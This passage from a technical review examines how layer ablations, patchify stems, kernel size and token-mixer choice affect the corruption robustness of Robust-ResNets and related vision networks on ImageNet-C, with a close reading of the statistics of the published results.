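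Changing which activation layer the ablation keeps also changes the amount of nonlinearity. At each position in the first stage, the original Up-Inverted block applies ReLU to 96, then 384, then 96 values. Keeping only the middle layer preserves two thirds of these operations, while keeping only the first or last preserves one sixth.

The Inverted block's second convolution, which is depthwise, also works on the widened channels. Keeping only the activation after it gives an error of 48.5, 2.1 points worse than the best position but 11.0 points better than the position after the channels narrow again. Most of the increase in error thus comes from having no activation in the wide part of the block.

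### One normalization layer per block

Batch normalization is much less sensitive to position. This table covers all four networks and again shows corruption error with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Block | All three normalizations | Only after the 1st convolution | Only after the 2nd | Only after the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 50.1 (79.7) | 49.3 (79.4) | 49.5 (79.5) | 50.7 (79.3) |
| Inverted | 47.7 (80.0) | 47.0 (80.4) | 49.3 (80.0) | 46.8 (80.1) |
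| Up-Inverted | 47.9 (79.7) | 45.0 (80.5) | 47.0 (80.4) | 46.8 (80.1) |
| Down-Inverted | 49.0 (79.6) | 46.4 (80.5) | 46.1 (80.7) | 46.5 (80.8) |

The best and worst positions for a normalization layer within a block differ by 0.4 to 2.5 points, compared with 10 to 18 points for an activation layer. This makes sense, because the position of a normalization layer doesn't affect whether two convolutions collapse into one.

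Error falls most in Up-Inverted (from 47.9 to 45.0) and Down-Inverted (from 49.0 to 46.1), by 2.9 points each. The DW network improves by at most 0.8 points and does slightly worse with the normalization in the last position, while Inverted gets 1.6 points worse with it in the middle position. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the normalization after the first convolution, which gives the lowest error in two of the blocks and is within 0.3 points of the lowest in the other two.

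With that position, accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by 2.0 to 4.3 points, more than corruption error falls in any of the four networks. Fewer normalization layers may therefore help more with unfamiliar styles than with image corruptions such as noise and blur.

### Two pairs of identical rows

The table of normalization results almost certainly contains a copying error. The Up-Inverted network with only its second normalization layer has the same clean accuracy and the same results on all four robustness test sets, to the first decimal place, as the Inverted network with only its first. The two networks also match on all five numbers when each has only its third normalization layer. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to match this closely by chance even once.

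The matching rows correspond to the same role in the two blocks. In one pair the normalization follows the widening convolution, and in the other it follows the narrowing one. Someone filling in the table by role could have entered one network's results under both, but this is only a guess.

The error appears in Wang and colleagues' 2023 text formatted for ICLR, the conference that published the paper. Their code repository doesn't show which network the numbers belong to, because it has weights and scores only for the four final networks that combine all three changes.

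The largest Up-Inverted gain, from 47.9 to 45.0, does not come from a duplicated row, so it holds whichever network the duplicated results belong to. But if they belong to Up-Inverted, the only remaining result for Inverted is the 49.3 with the middle normalization, which is worse than the original network's 47.7.

### How much of the gain comes from clean accuracy

Removing layers often also raises clean accuracy. The table corrects for this gain at the same rate used for the stems, about 2.1 points less corruption error for each extra point of clean accuracy. The table covers the best activation position and the recommended normalization position.

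| Layer kept | Block | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Predicted change in error (points) | Actual change in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One activation | DW | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| One activation | Inverted | +0.7 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| One activation | Up-Inverted | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| One normalization | DW | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| One normalization | Inverted | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
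| One normalization | Up-Inverted | +0.8 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| One normalization | Down-Inverted | +0.9 | −1.9 | −2.6 |

For activations, the predicted and actual changes agree to within 0.3 points. A single well-placed activation makes these three networks slightly better or worse classifiers, and their corruption error changes accordingly, with no sign of extra effective robustness.

Removing normalization layers lowers the error by 0.7 to 1.4 points more than predicted in three networks, and by 0.2 points less than predicted in Inverted, whose row is doubtful. A small gain in effective robustness is therefore plausible. It is at most about a quarter of the raw gain from a P16 stem, and unlike that gain, it depends heavily on a trend line drawn through two networks.

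Chance could also explain some of these differences. Each result again comes from a single run, and the standard deviation between runs of the final networks was 0.2 to 0.6 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as large. Picking the best of three equally good positions would also produce an apparent gain of 0.2 to 0.5 points by chance. The activation results of +0.4 and −0.6 are within this range of variation, but the normalization gains of 2.6 and 2.9 are not.

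### Faster training

Wang and colleagues also report that removing a few normalization layers speeds up training by up to 23% and uses less GPU memory. They don't give a table of timings or say which network or hardware the 23% refers to, so it is best read as an upper limit.

Such a speed-up is plausible even though the number of operations hardly changes. Normalization needs little arithmetic but has to read and write every value in the feature map. In the first stage, a layer with 384 channels on a 56×56 grid holds about 1.2 million values per image, and training also keeps data from the forward pass in memory to compute gradients. The gain probably doesn't carry over to inference, since software can merge batch normalization into the preceding convolution after training.

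### ConvNeXt's steps and networks without batch normalization

No other group appears to have cut a block's activation or normalization layers from three to one and measured the effect on corruption error. The closest independent test is Liu and colleagues' redesign of ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt. They report clean accuracy after every step but corruption error only for the finished networks.

| Step | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 scale (%) | Clean accuracy, ResNet-200 scale (%) |
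|---|---|---|
| Before removing layers | 80.62 | 82.19 |
| One activation per block | 81.27 | 82.71 |
| One normalization per block | 81.41 | 83.17 |

Removing activations added 0.65 points at the smaller scale, the same gain as enlarging the kernel from 3×3 to 7×7. This is well above the standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.14 points over three runs. Removing normalization layers then added only 0.14 points, close to the variation between runs, though it added 0.46 at the larger scale. Liu and colleagues also tried an extra batch normalization at the start of the block and found no improvement.

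The ConvNeXt block keeps its normalization after the first convolution and its activation after the second, which widens the channels. The same positions did best in Wang and colleagues' Up-Inverted network, whose block is most like ConvNeXt's. Both studies found higher clean accuracy with this layout, but Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt results don't show whether it adds any robustness beyond what comes with that accuracy gain.

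Other researchers have removed normalization. Normalization keeps deep networks trainable by shrinking the output of each block's main branch before the residual connection adds it to the input. *NoMorelization* (2022) describes several substitutes, including careful initialization, a learned multiplier on the branch, and rescaling the weights rather than the activations. On clean ImageNet images, normalizer-free ResNets built this way are about as accurate as ordinary ones, and NFNet, a later design that also limits the size of training updates, was more accurate than the leading convolutional networks of its time. NFNet's regularization helped networks with batch normalization more than those without it, so the training recipe probably explains part of NFNet's success.

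*Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested a normalizer-free ResNet-50 on images with altered colours, which are not among the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found that removing batch normalization raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 13.57% to 23.56%. It also reports robustness to several other shifts, but only after adding more data augmentation, so that result can't be attributed to removing batch normalization.

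Two other studies did measure corruption error, but neither tested Wang and colleagues' change. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) compared three convolutional architectures with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with small images and ten classes. Removing batch normalization helped against noise. For the other corruptions, the differences were about as large as the random error, so it was unclear whether removal helped or hurt.

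*Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022) trains a ResNet-50 to imitate a copy of itself that has no batch normalization. In a preliminary experiment without tuning, this lowered its mCE from 80.1 to 76.5. Most of the improvement came from the contrast corruption, where the ratio to AlexNet's error fell by 17 points, and the three noise corruptions, where it fell by 10 to 12 points each. Changes on the other eleven corruptions nearly cancel out, with frost 10 points worse and fog 7 points better. The baseline was also weak, because Hendrycks and Dietterich's standard ResNet-50, with batch normalization, has an mCE of 76.7, almost the same as the improved network.

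## Combining the three changes and testing whether the gains add up

Wang and colleagues tested a patchify stem, larger kernels, and fewer activation and normalization layers separately. They also trained their four depthwise ResNets with each pair of these changes and with all three, and they call the networks with all three Robust-ResNets. The combinations are needed to see how the changes work together, because two changes may protect against the same damage, in which case the second adds little once the first is in place.

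The combined networks use 16-pixel patches (P16) and 11×11 kernels, except that the Inverted network uses 7×7 kernels. Each block keeps the normalization after its first convolution and one activation, in the position that worked best in the separate test.

### Corruption error for seven combinations

The table shows the plain average corruption error in per cent. For comparison, DeiT-S has 42.8.

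| Changes | DW | Inverted | Up-Inverted | Down-Inverted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| P16 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| Fewer layers | 49.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| P16 and large kernel | 42.5 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| P16 and fewer layers | 43.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| Large kernel and fewer layers | 45.2 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
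| All three | 42.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.7 |

The eighth combination, a large kernel alone, is missing because Wang and colleagues show those results only as points in a graph.

The row for fewer layers comes from the normalization test, which Wang and colleagues ran on blocks that had already lost two activations, so its figures include both removals. In Up-Inverted, removing the extra activations lowers the error from 47.9 to 47.3, and then removing the extra normalizations lowers it to 45.0, so normalization accounts for 2.3 of the 2.9 points. In Down-Inverted, the activations account for 2.4 points and the normalizations for 0.2. Wang and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments in which removing only normalization layers brought no improvement. The 47.0 for Inverted is one of the duplicated figures in their normalization table and may belong to Up-Inverted.

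All four Robust-ResNets have a lower corruption error than DeiT-S, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Their clean accuracy is similar, at 79.0% to 79.9% compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S. On average, though, P16 with fewer layers does exactly as well as all three changes together.

### The gain from each change when the other two are present

The gain from each change is the error of the network with only the other two changes minus the error of the network with all three. A negative gain means that adding the change raised the error.

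| Change added last | DW | Inverted | Up-Inverted | Down-Inverted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P16 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Fewer layers | 0.2 | −1.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Large kernel | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

The stem contributes the most on average. By itself it lowers the mean error by 5.1 points, nearly three quarters of the 7.0 points from all three changes together, and it still lowers the error by a further 2.9 points when added last. However, using fewer layers contributes more than P16 in Up-Inverted and about as much in Down-Inverted.

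Accounting for clean accuracy strengthens the case for the stem. Networks with a large kernel and fewer layers but the original ResNet stem reach 80.4% to 81.4% clean accuracy, and replacing that stem with P16 lowers it by 1.0 to 2.2 points. At the earlier rate of about 2.1 points of corruption error per point of clean accuracy, their corruption error should rise by 2 to 5 points, but it falls by 2.0 to 4.6 points. P16 therefore adds about six points of effective robustness on average. By the same calculation, a large kernel or fewer layers adds none when it is the last change made. The rate is based on only two ResNets, but the difference between the stem and the other changes would remain even if the rate were considerably off.

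However, a network can have low raw corruption error without P16. Up-Inverted with the ResNet stem, 11×11 kernels and fewer layers has an error of 42.9, level with DeiT-S, and its clean accuracy of 81.4% is 1.6 points higher. ConvNeXt-T has a similar design, with a 4-pixel stem, and similar results. This helps explain how ConvNeXt-T can be robust even though a 4-pixel stem by itself usually raised the error.

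### Overlap between the stem and the kernel

An interaction measures how far the joint effect of two changes departs from the sum of their separate effects. If $E_{11}$ is the error with both changes, $E_{10}$ and $E_{01}$ are the errors with one of them, and $E_{00}$ is the error with neither, then

$$I=E_{11}-E_{10}-E_{01}+E_{00}$$

$I$ is zero when the gains add up and positive when they overlap. For the stem and kernel in the DW network with fewer layers, $I = 42.3-43.0-45.2+49.3 = 3.4$ points.

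| Pair of changes | Rest of the network | DW | Inverted | Up-Inverted | Down-Inverted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P16 and fewer layers | 3×3 kernels | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| P16 and large kernel | fewer layers | +3.4 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +3.7 | +2.3 |
| Large kernel and fewer layers | P16 stem | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.9 |

The gains from P16 and from fewer layers add up almost exactly, which suggests that they work in different ways. The gains from P16 and from a large kernel overlap heavily. In networks with fewer layers, the larger kernel lowers the error by an average of 2.3 points with the ResNet stem and 0 points with P16.

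Grid spacing is a likely reason. After the ResNet stem, neighbouring positions in the first stage are 4 pixels apart, so an 11×11 kernel spans about 44 pixels. After a P16 stem they are 16 pixels apart, so a 3×3 kernel spans 48. The patchify stem therefore already gives the early blocks most of the reach that a larger kernel would add. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

### Seed variation and the pairs that beat the full combination

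In two of the blocks, a pair of changes gives a lower error than all three. The Inverted block has an error of 41.1 with P16 and a large kernel, and 42.1 with all three changes. The Down-Inverted block has an error of 40.7 with P16 and fewer layers, and 41.6 with all three. If these gaps are real, adding the third change raises the error in both blocks.

A network's result also depends on its random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training images. Wang and colleagues trained each of the four Robust-ResNets with three seeds.

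| Robust-ResNet | Error in the main table (%) | Mean of three runs (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 42.3 | 41.7 | 0.6 |
| Inverted | 42.1 | 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Up-Inverted | 40.9 | 41.2 | 0.4 |
| Down-Inverted | 41.6 | 41.8 | 0.2 |

Pooling the four standard deviations gives about 0.4 points. Two single runs of the same network would then often differ by half a point, and a gap between single runs must exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The winning pairs lead the three-run means by 0.8 points in Inverted and 1.1 in Down-Inverted. The threshold for comparing one run with a mean of three is about 1.0, so the Down-Inverted gap alone exceeds it, and only slightly. That gap is also one of the largest among several comparisons, which makes a lucky run more plausible. The data can't show that the third change harms either network, but they give no reason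 to add it.

This calculation assumes that the pairs vary as much between seeds as the full networks do, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The stem's average gain of 2.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance, which alone would move an average over four blocks by only about 0.6 points. The average gain of 1.0 points from fewer layers is also larger than 0.6, but it combines two blocks with clear gains and two with none.

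Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared variants of a recognition method on ImageNet-R, using three seeds for each. Two variants differed by 0.03 points on average, with standard deviations below 0.4, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to +1.7 points.

Clean accuracy seems to vary less across seeds than corruption error. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a standard deviation of 0.1 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds. The standard deviations for the Robust-ResNets are similar, at 0.1 to 0.2 points. A seed count adequate for clean accuracy may therefore be too small for corruption error.

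### What a full factorial design would add

A full factorial design trains every combination of the changes, here eight per block. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study from another field, explains that adding or removing one component at a time takes fewer runs but misses cases where two components help only in combination. Wang and colleagues come close to a full factorial design but give no figures for the large kernel alone and have repeated runs for only one combination in each block.

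Training five seeds for each of the eight combinations would take 40 runs per block, or 160 for all four blocks. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, this would be enough to estimate the average effect of each change in a block to within about a quarter of a point and each interaction to within about half a point. That would be precise enough to tell whether large kernels are useless or slightly harmful after a P16 stem.

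Activation and normalization could also be tested as separate factors, which would double the number of combinations to 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* also had four components and ran a carefully chosen eight of the 16 combinations. Running only those eight keeps the average effect of each component separate from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes some of those interactions with one another. For the Robust-ResNets, where the overlap between stem and kernel is the main finding, all 16 would be worth running.

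*Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows why the extra runs can be useful. It tested four optional components of a search algorithm in all 16 combinations, with 30 runs per combination on each of 29 test problems. One component made the algorithm worse, and its effect depended on whether another was present. The simplified algorithm ranked better than the original.

Even a full factorial design would treat the stem's several changes as one factor, so separating the effect of the patches from that of the added depth would require another factor.

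### Robust-ResNets at the scale of DeiT-B

Wang and colleagues also enlarged the four networks to roughly match the computation of DeiT-B, which needs 17.6 billion operations per image. They widened the stages to 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 channels and added more than 20 blocks to the third stage.

| Network | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 17.6 | 81.8 | 37.9 |
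| Robust-ResNet, DW | 17.2 | 80.5 | 38.8 |
| Robust-ResNet, Inverted | 17.1 | 81.6 | 35.5 |
| Robust-ResNet, Up-Inverted | 17.1 | 81.9 | 35.1 |
| Robust-ResNet, Down-Inverted | 17.3 | 81.3 | 35.6 |

Three of the four networks have an error 2.3 to 2.8 points lower than DeiT-B's, a wider lead than at the smaller scale. The DW network's error is 0.9 points higher than DeiT-B's, and its clean accuracy is also lower. It is the only one whose block narrows the channels in the middle instead of widening them, so the type of block seems to matter more in larger networks.

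Part of the lead over DeiT-B may come from training, since only the Robust-ResNets used ConvNeXt's recipe. Wang and colleagues did not train large networks with only one or two of the changes, so it is unclear whether the stem still matters most at this scale.

### Distillation from DeiT-S

Distillation with DeiT-S as the teacher barely changed any student's error. The table gives each block's corruption error with and without the teacher, which allows a further comparison of the ordinary and modified networks.

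| Block | Ordinary, no teacher (%) | Ordinary, with teacher (%) | Robust-ResNet, no teacher (%) | Robust-ResNet, with teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 50.1 | 50.8 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Inverted | 47.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Up-Inverted | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Down-Inverted | 49.0 | 48.5 | 41.6 | 41.0 |

The three changes together lowered the error by an average of 7.0 points without the teacher and 7.5 points with it. Most of the changes caused by the teacher are no larger than the variation between seeds, so the distilled networks also serve as a second set of training runs. In these runs, the reduction is again more than five points in all four blocks.

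### ImageNet-A

The Robust-ResNets do much worse than DeiT-S on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. The table shows accuracy with test images of 224 and 320 pixels per side.

| Network | Accuracy at 224 pixels (%) | Accuracy at 320 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| DeiT-S | 19.9 | 23.6 |
| Robust-ResNet, DW | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| Robust-ResNet, Inverted | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| Robust-ResNet, Up-Inverted | 12.5 | 19.0 |
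| Robust-ResNet, Down-Inverted | 14.0 | 21.2 |

At 224 pixels, the Robust-ResNets trail DeiT-S on ImageNet-A by 5.9 to 8.1 points, although they beat it on corrupted images, renditions and sketches. At 320 pixels, the gap shrinks to between 1.3 and 4.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger images help because objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than in ordinary ImageNet photographs. But DeiT-S also uses 16-pixel patches, so coarse patches alone can't explain why the Robust-ResNets fall behind it.

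The three changes may not have caused the shortfall. All four Robust-ResNets beat ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues give no ImageNet-A results for the depthwise networks before the changes, so the changes could have raised or lowered their accuracy on this test set.

### Support from other groups

No other group appears to have retrained the Robust-ResNets or repeated the combinations on ImageNet-C. Outsiders can use the published weights to check the scores of the four final networks, but not the differences between combinations, which are the evidence for the effect of each change. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that large-kernel convolutional networks could match transformers. They describe this as the first such result for purely convolutional networks, although Wang and colleagues had reported much the same two years earlier. The networks Chen and colleagues tested differ from the Robust-ResNets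 in too many ways for the study to count as a replication.

The nearest outside support for the stem comes from *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025). The study trained ResNet-50 with stem kernels of different sizes on five small image collections, including pets, birds, cars and aircraft, and tested it on images with added Gaussian noise. Networks with larger stem kernels made fewer errors, as did networks that received smaller images. In these controlled comparisons, a wide first filter helped without any change to the token mixer, as it did in the Robust-ResNets. But the study tested only Gaussian noise, and the gains from P16 on ImageNet-C are too large to come from noise alone.

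Their results also show that robustness to noise can vary widely between seeds. Across four ResNet-50 variants trained with five seeds each, the standard deviation of accuracy on noisy images was 0.6 to 3.2 points on four of the datasets and as high as 11.4 points on the pet photographs. Training is probably less stable on small datasets than on ImageNet, but comparing two designs with a single run each on data like these could easily rank them in the wrong order.

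## Replacing self-attention with convolution, pooling or MLP mixing

The Robust-ResNets have no self-attention but slightly lower corruption error than DeiT-S, so a network of that size doesn't need attention to be robust, though attention could still help. A direct test would change only a network's token mixer and compare corruption error before and after. Few experiments on ImageNet-C come close to this, and much of the evidence comes from looser comparisons.

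### What each token mixer computes

Most token mixers compute a weighted sum over positions:

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the list of features at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is its weight in the output at position $i$. The mixers differ in how they set these weights.

| Token mixer | Weight $A_{ij}$ | Changes with the image | Reach | Assumption about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ | yes | whole grid | the content of two positions shows how relevant they are to each other |
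| Depthwise convolution | learned for each offset between $i$ and $j$ | no | kernel | nearby positions matter most, and the same pattern is useful everywhere |
| Average pooling | the same for every position in the window | no | window | neighbouring positions hold similar information |
| MLP mixing | learned for each pair of positions | no | whole grid | each place in the picture has a stable role |

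MLP mixing needs many weights. A single layer on a 14×14 grid has 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights and works only at that grid size. MLP-Mixer, the best-known network of this kind, uses two such layers with an activation between them.

State-space models such as Mamba read the tokens one after another and keep a running summary $h_t$:

$$h_t=F h_{t-1}+G x_t,\qquad z_t=H h_t$$

In Mamba, the matrices $F$, $G$ and $H$ depend on the input, so the mixing adapts to the image, as in attention. But a token receives information only from tokens before it in the reading order, so VMamba, a version for images, scans the grid in four directions.

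### Attention modules added to convolutional networks

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, argued that attention is crucial to ViT's robustness. As evidence, they compared seven convolutional networks with built-in attention modules, all from the timm library, with a plain ResNet-50 and a ViT-S/16. The modules are simpler than self-attention. Gather-excite (GE) rescales features using a summary of their surroundings, selective kernels (SK) weight the outputs of different kernel sizes, and global context (GC) adds a summary of the whole image to every position.

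| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| ResNet-34 with SK | 22.3 | 3.5 | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 with SK | 27.5 | 6.1 | 28.3 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-L with GE | 31.1 | 5.1 | 29.9 | 21.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 with GC | 13.7 | 7.4 | 32.7 | 20.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22.0 | 6.4 | 26.1 | 22.5 |

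A higher ImageNet-O score means better detection of unknown classes. Most of the networks with modules beat ResNet-50, but they differ from it in size, and Paul and Chen acknowledge that they were trained differently from ViT-S/16. None of them has a counterpart trained the same way without the module. ViT-S/16 is the only network in the table with full self-attention, yet on ImageNet-R it is less than one point better than ResNet-50 and worse than every other network. The experiment did not include ImageNet-C, so it can't show whether attention lowers corruption error.

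### ViT and BiT by type of corruption

Paul and Chen compared whole ViT and BiT networks on ImageNet-C after pretraining both on ImageNet-21K. The table groups their results for individual corruptions at the highest severity. In each of the two ViT-BiT pairs, the networks have nearly equal clean accuracy and BiT is larger.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy, noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) |
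|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT r50×3 | 217 | 84.0 | 36.8 | 27.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 84.0 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 51.5 | 43.3 |
| BiT r101×3 | 388 | 84.7 | 37.0 | 31.4 | 42.9 | 39.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 305 | 85.2 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 56.7 | 50.6 |

Paul and Chen write that ViT does consistently better except under changed contrast, but in their results ViT-B/16 also does worse on noise, where it trails the BiT of equal clean accuracy by 11.8 points. Even the smallest BiT, with only 80% clean accuracy, scores higher on noise (26.9%). This fits poorly with the idea that attention works mainly by smoothing out noise. ViT-B/16 leads by 8.3 points on blur and 9.0 on weather. ViT-L/16 leads on all four corruption groups, but by only 3.4 points on noise.

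The unweighted average error over all severities is 35.9% for ViT-L/16 and 45.8% for BiT r101×3. ViT-L/16's error is lower by between 1.9 points (contrast) and 21.9 points (glass blur). These averages are consistent with Paul and Chen's mCE values of 45.5 and 58.3. Chen and colleagues list the same two values alongside RepLKNet's 36.5, so they probably took them from Paul and Chen, which would help explain why their mCE and accuracy figures disagree.

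The larger ViT and BiT models are reasonably well matched in size and pretraining data but differ in other ways. ViT has a 16-pixel patchify stem and BiT has a ResNet stem, and switching from a ResNet stem to a patchify stem lowered the error of Wang and colleagues' ResNets by about five points. BiT also uses group normalization, and the two families used different optimizers and regularization. Attention may account for part of ViT's ten-point lead, but these results don't show how much.

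### MLP-Mixer

MLP-Mixer is a useful comparison because it resembles ViT in most respects other than the token mixer. Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested two Mixers, four convolutional networks and 14 transformers, using published weights. They concluded that Mixers do about as well as convolutional networks on ImageNet-C and that transformers do significantly better.

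Unlike the usual mCE, their "mCE" covers only severities 2 and 5 and is not divided by AlexNet's error. The printed formula subtracts one severity's error from the other, and the text describes a sum, but the reported values make sense only as an average of the two.

| Network | Token mixer | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Error at severities 2 and 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolution | 138 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
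| GoogLeNet | convolution | 7 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 26 | 76.0 | 65.5 |
| Mixer-L | MLP | 208 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Mixer-B | MLP | 60 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | attention | 5 | 71.9 | 60.1 |
| ViT-B | attention | 86 | 75.7 | 58.6 |

Mixer-B and ResNet-50 have the same corruption error, 65.54%, although Mixer-B's clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Linear interpolation between GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 predicts an error of about 68.2% at Mixer-B's clean accuracy, 2.7 points above its reported error. Mixer-L has a lower error than VGG-16 despite its lower clean accuracy. The Mixers therefore look somewhat more robust than these older convolutional networks at equal clean accuracy. However, the match between Mixer-B and ResNet-50 to the second decimal could be a copying error, which would undermine the Mixer-B comparison.

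*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reached the same view by comparing networks with similar clean accuracy, and found that both ViT and Mixer tend to be more robust than convolutional networks. In its clearest example, which involves ViT rather than Mixer, ViT-B/16 classifies 58.9% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 52.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with extra weakly labelled images. Both have about 81% clean accuracy. The disagreement with Morrison and colleagues about Mixers is therefore largely about whether to account for clean accuracy.

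Attention still does better than MLP mixing. DeiT-Ti's corruption error is 5.5 points lower than Mixer-B's at nearly the same clean accuracy, with a twelfth of the weights. Attention and MLP mixing both combine information from the whole grid of patches, so reach alone can't explain the gap. It might arise because attention's weights adapt to the image, but differences in training could explain it equally well. Mixer-L has more than three times as many weights as Mixer-B but is 4.3 points less accurate on clean images, which suggests that its training recipe did not suit it, whereas much of DeiT's accuracy comes from a carefully tuned recipe.

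### State-space models

The published tests of state-space models on ImageNet-C cover all 19 corruptions on 5,000 validation images and divide each error by ResNet-50's instead of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 therefore scores 100, and the figures aren't comparable with ordinary mCE. The table gives the average ratio for each group of the 15 standard corruptions and for all 19.

| Network | Token mixer | Clean accuracy (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 19 |
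|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | convolution | 81.9 | 50.6 | 80.7 | 75.1 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| Swin-T | attention in windows | 80.9 | 70.2 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 | 77.9 |
| VMamba-T | state-space scan | 82.3 | 52.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 65.0 |
| MambaVision-T | scan, attention and convolution | 82.1 | 104.7 | 77.0 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 73.5 |

The last figure for MambaVision-T is the mean of its 19 ratios, because the published average of 66.6 does not match them.

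VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T are within three points of each other on noise, blur and digital corruptions. VMamba-T's small overall lead comes from weather, especially fog and frost. VMamba's lead grows to 6.4 points in the Small versions and shrinks to 3.2 in the Base versions. Although MambaVision-T contains attention, it is worse than ResNet-50 on noise. It is better than the other three networks on blur and weather, so a single average can hide opposite strengths. The networks have different stems and probably different training recipes, so these differences can't be attributed to the mixers.

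### Five mixers in one skeleton

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, ran a much more controlled comparison, though only on clean images. They use the name MetaFormer for a transformer block with the token mixer left open. What remains is the normalization, the residual connections and the MLP that mixes channels. Their own network, PoolFormer, fills the gap with average pooling over 3×3 windows:

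$$z_i=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\in N(i)}x_j-x_i$$

Here $N(i)$ is the window around position $i$. The formula subtracts $x_i$ because the residual connection adds the input back afterwards. The mixer has no learned weights.

Starting from a PoolFormer with 12 blocks, they replaced the pooling and retrained the network on ImageNet:

| Token mixer | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) |
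|---|---|---|---|
| None (each token passes through unchanged) | 11.9 | 1.8 | 74.3 |
| Fixed random matrix | 11.9, plus 21 frozen | 3.3 | 75.8 |
| Average pooling | 11.9 | 1.8 | 77.2 |
| Depthwise convolution | 11.9 | 1.8 | 78.1 |
| Pooling, then MLP mixing in the last two stages | 12.2 | 1.9 | 77.9 |
| Pooling, then attention in the last two stages | 16.5 | 2.5 | 81.0 |

The first four versions share the stem and training recipe, and the choice of mixer changes clean accuracy by at most 3.8 points. Removing the channel MLP lowers accuracy to 5.7%. The attention version is the most accurate, but it is also larger, and Yu and colleagues trained it with a smaller batch and a different normalization.

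The network without a mixer still combines positions, because its stem and downsampling layers use overlapping convolutions. In a follow-up, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, Yu, Si and colleagues (2022) built a mixer-free network with the layout of DeiT-S. This network mixes positions only in its stem and final averaging, and it reached 68.2% accuracy. Replacing its patchify stem with a convolutional one raised accuracy to 75.4%, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S, which uses attention.

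Neither paper reports corruption errors for pooling, random mixing or no mixing. Evaluating the pooling models on ImageNet-C would directly test whether local averaging alone is enough to protect a network against noise.

### Convolution against attention with the same stem

The follow-up paper does compare convolution and attention on ImageNet-C. ConvFormer uses 7×7 depthwise convolutions, with a 1×1 convolution before and after each, in all four stages. CAFormer is the same in the first two stages but uses ordinary self-attention in the last two, which contain more than half of the blocks. Both have the same overlapping 7×7 stem, the same number of channels and blocks, and nearly the same number of weights and operations. The table covers four sizes of each model, trained only on ImageNet, with 224×224 images and after further training at 384×384.

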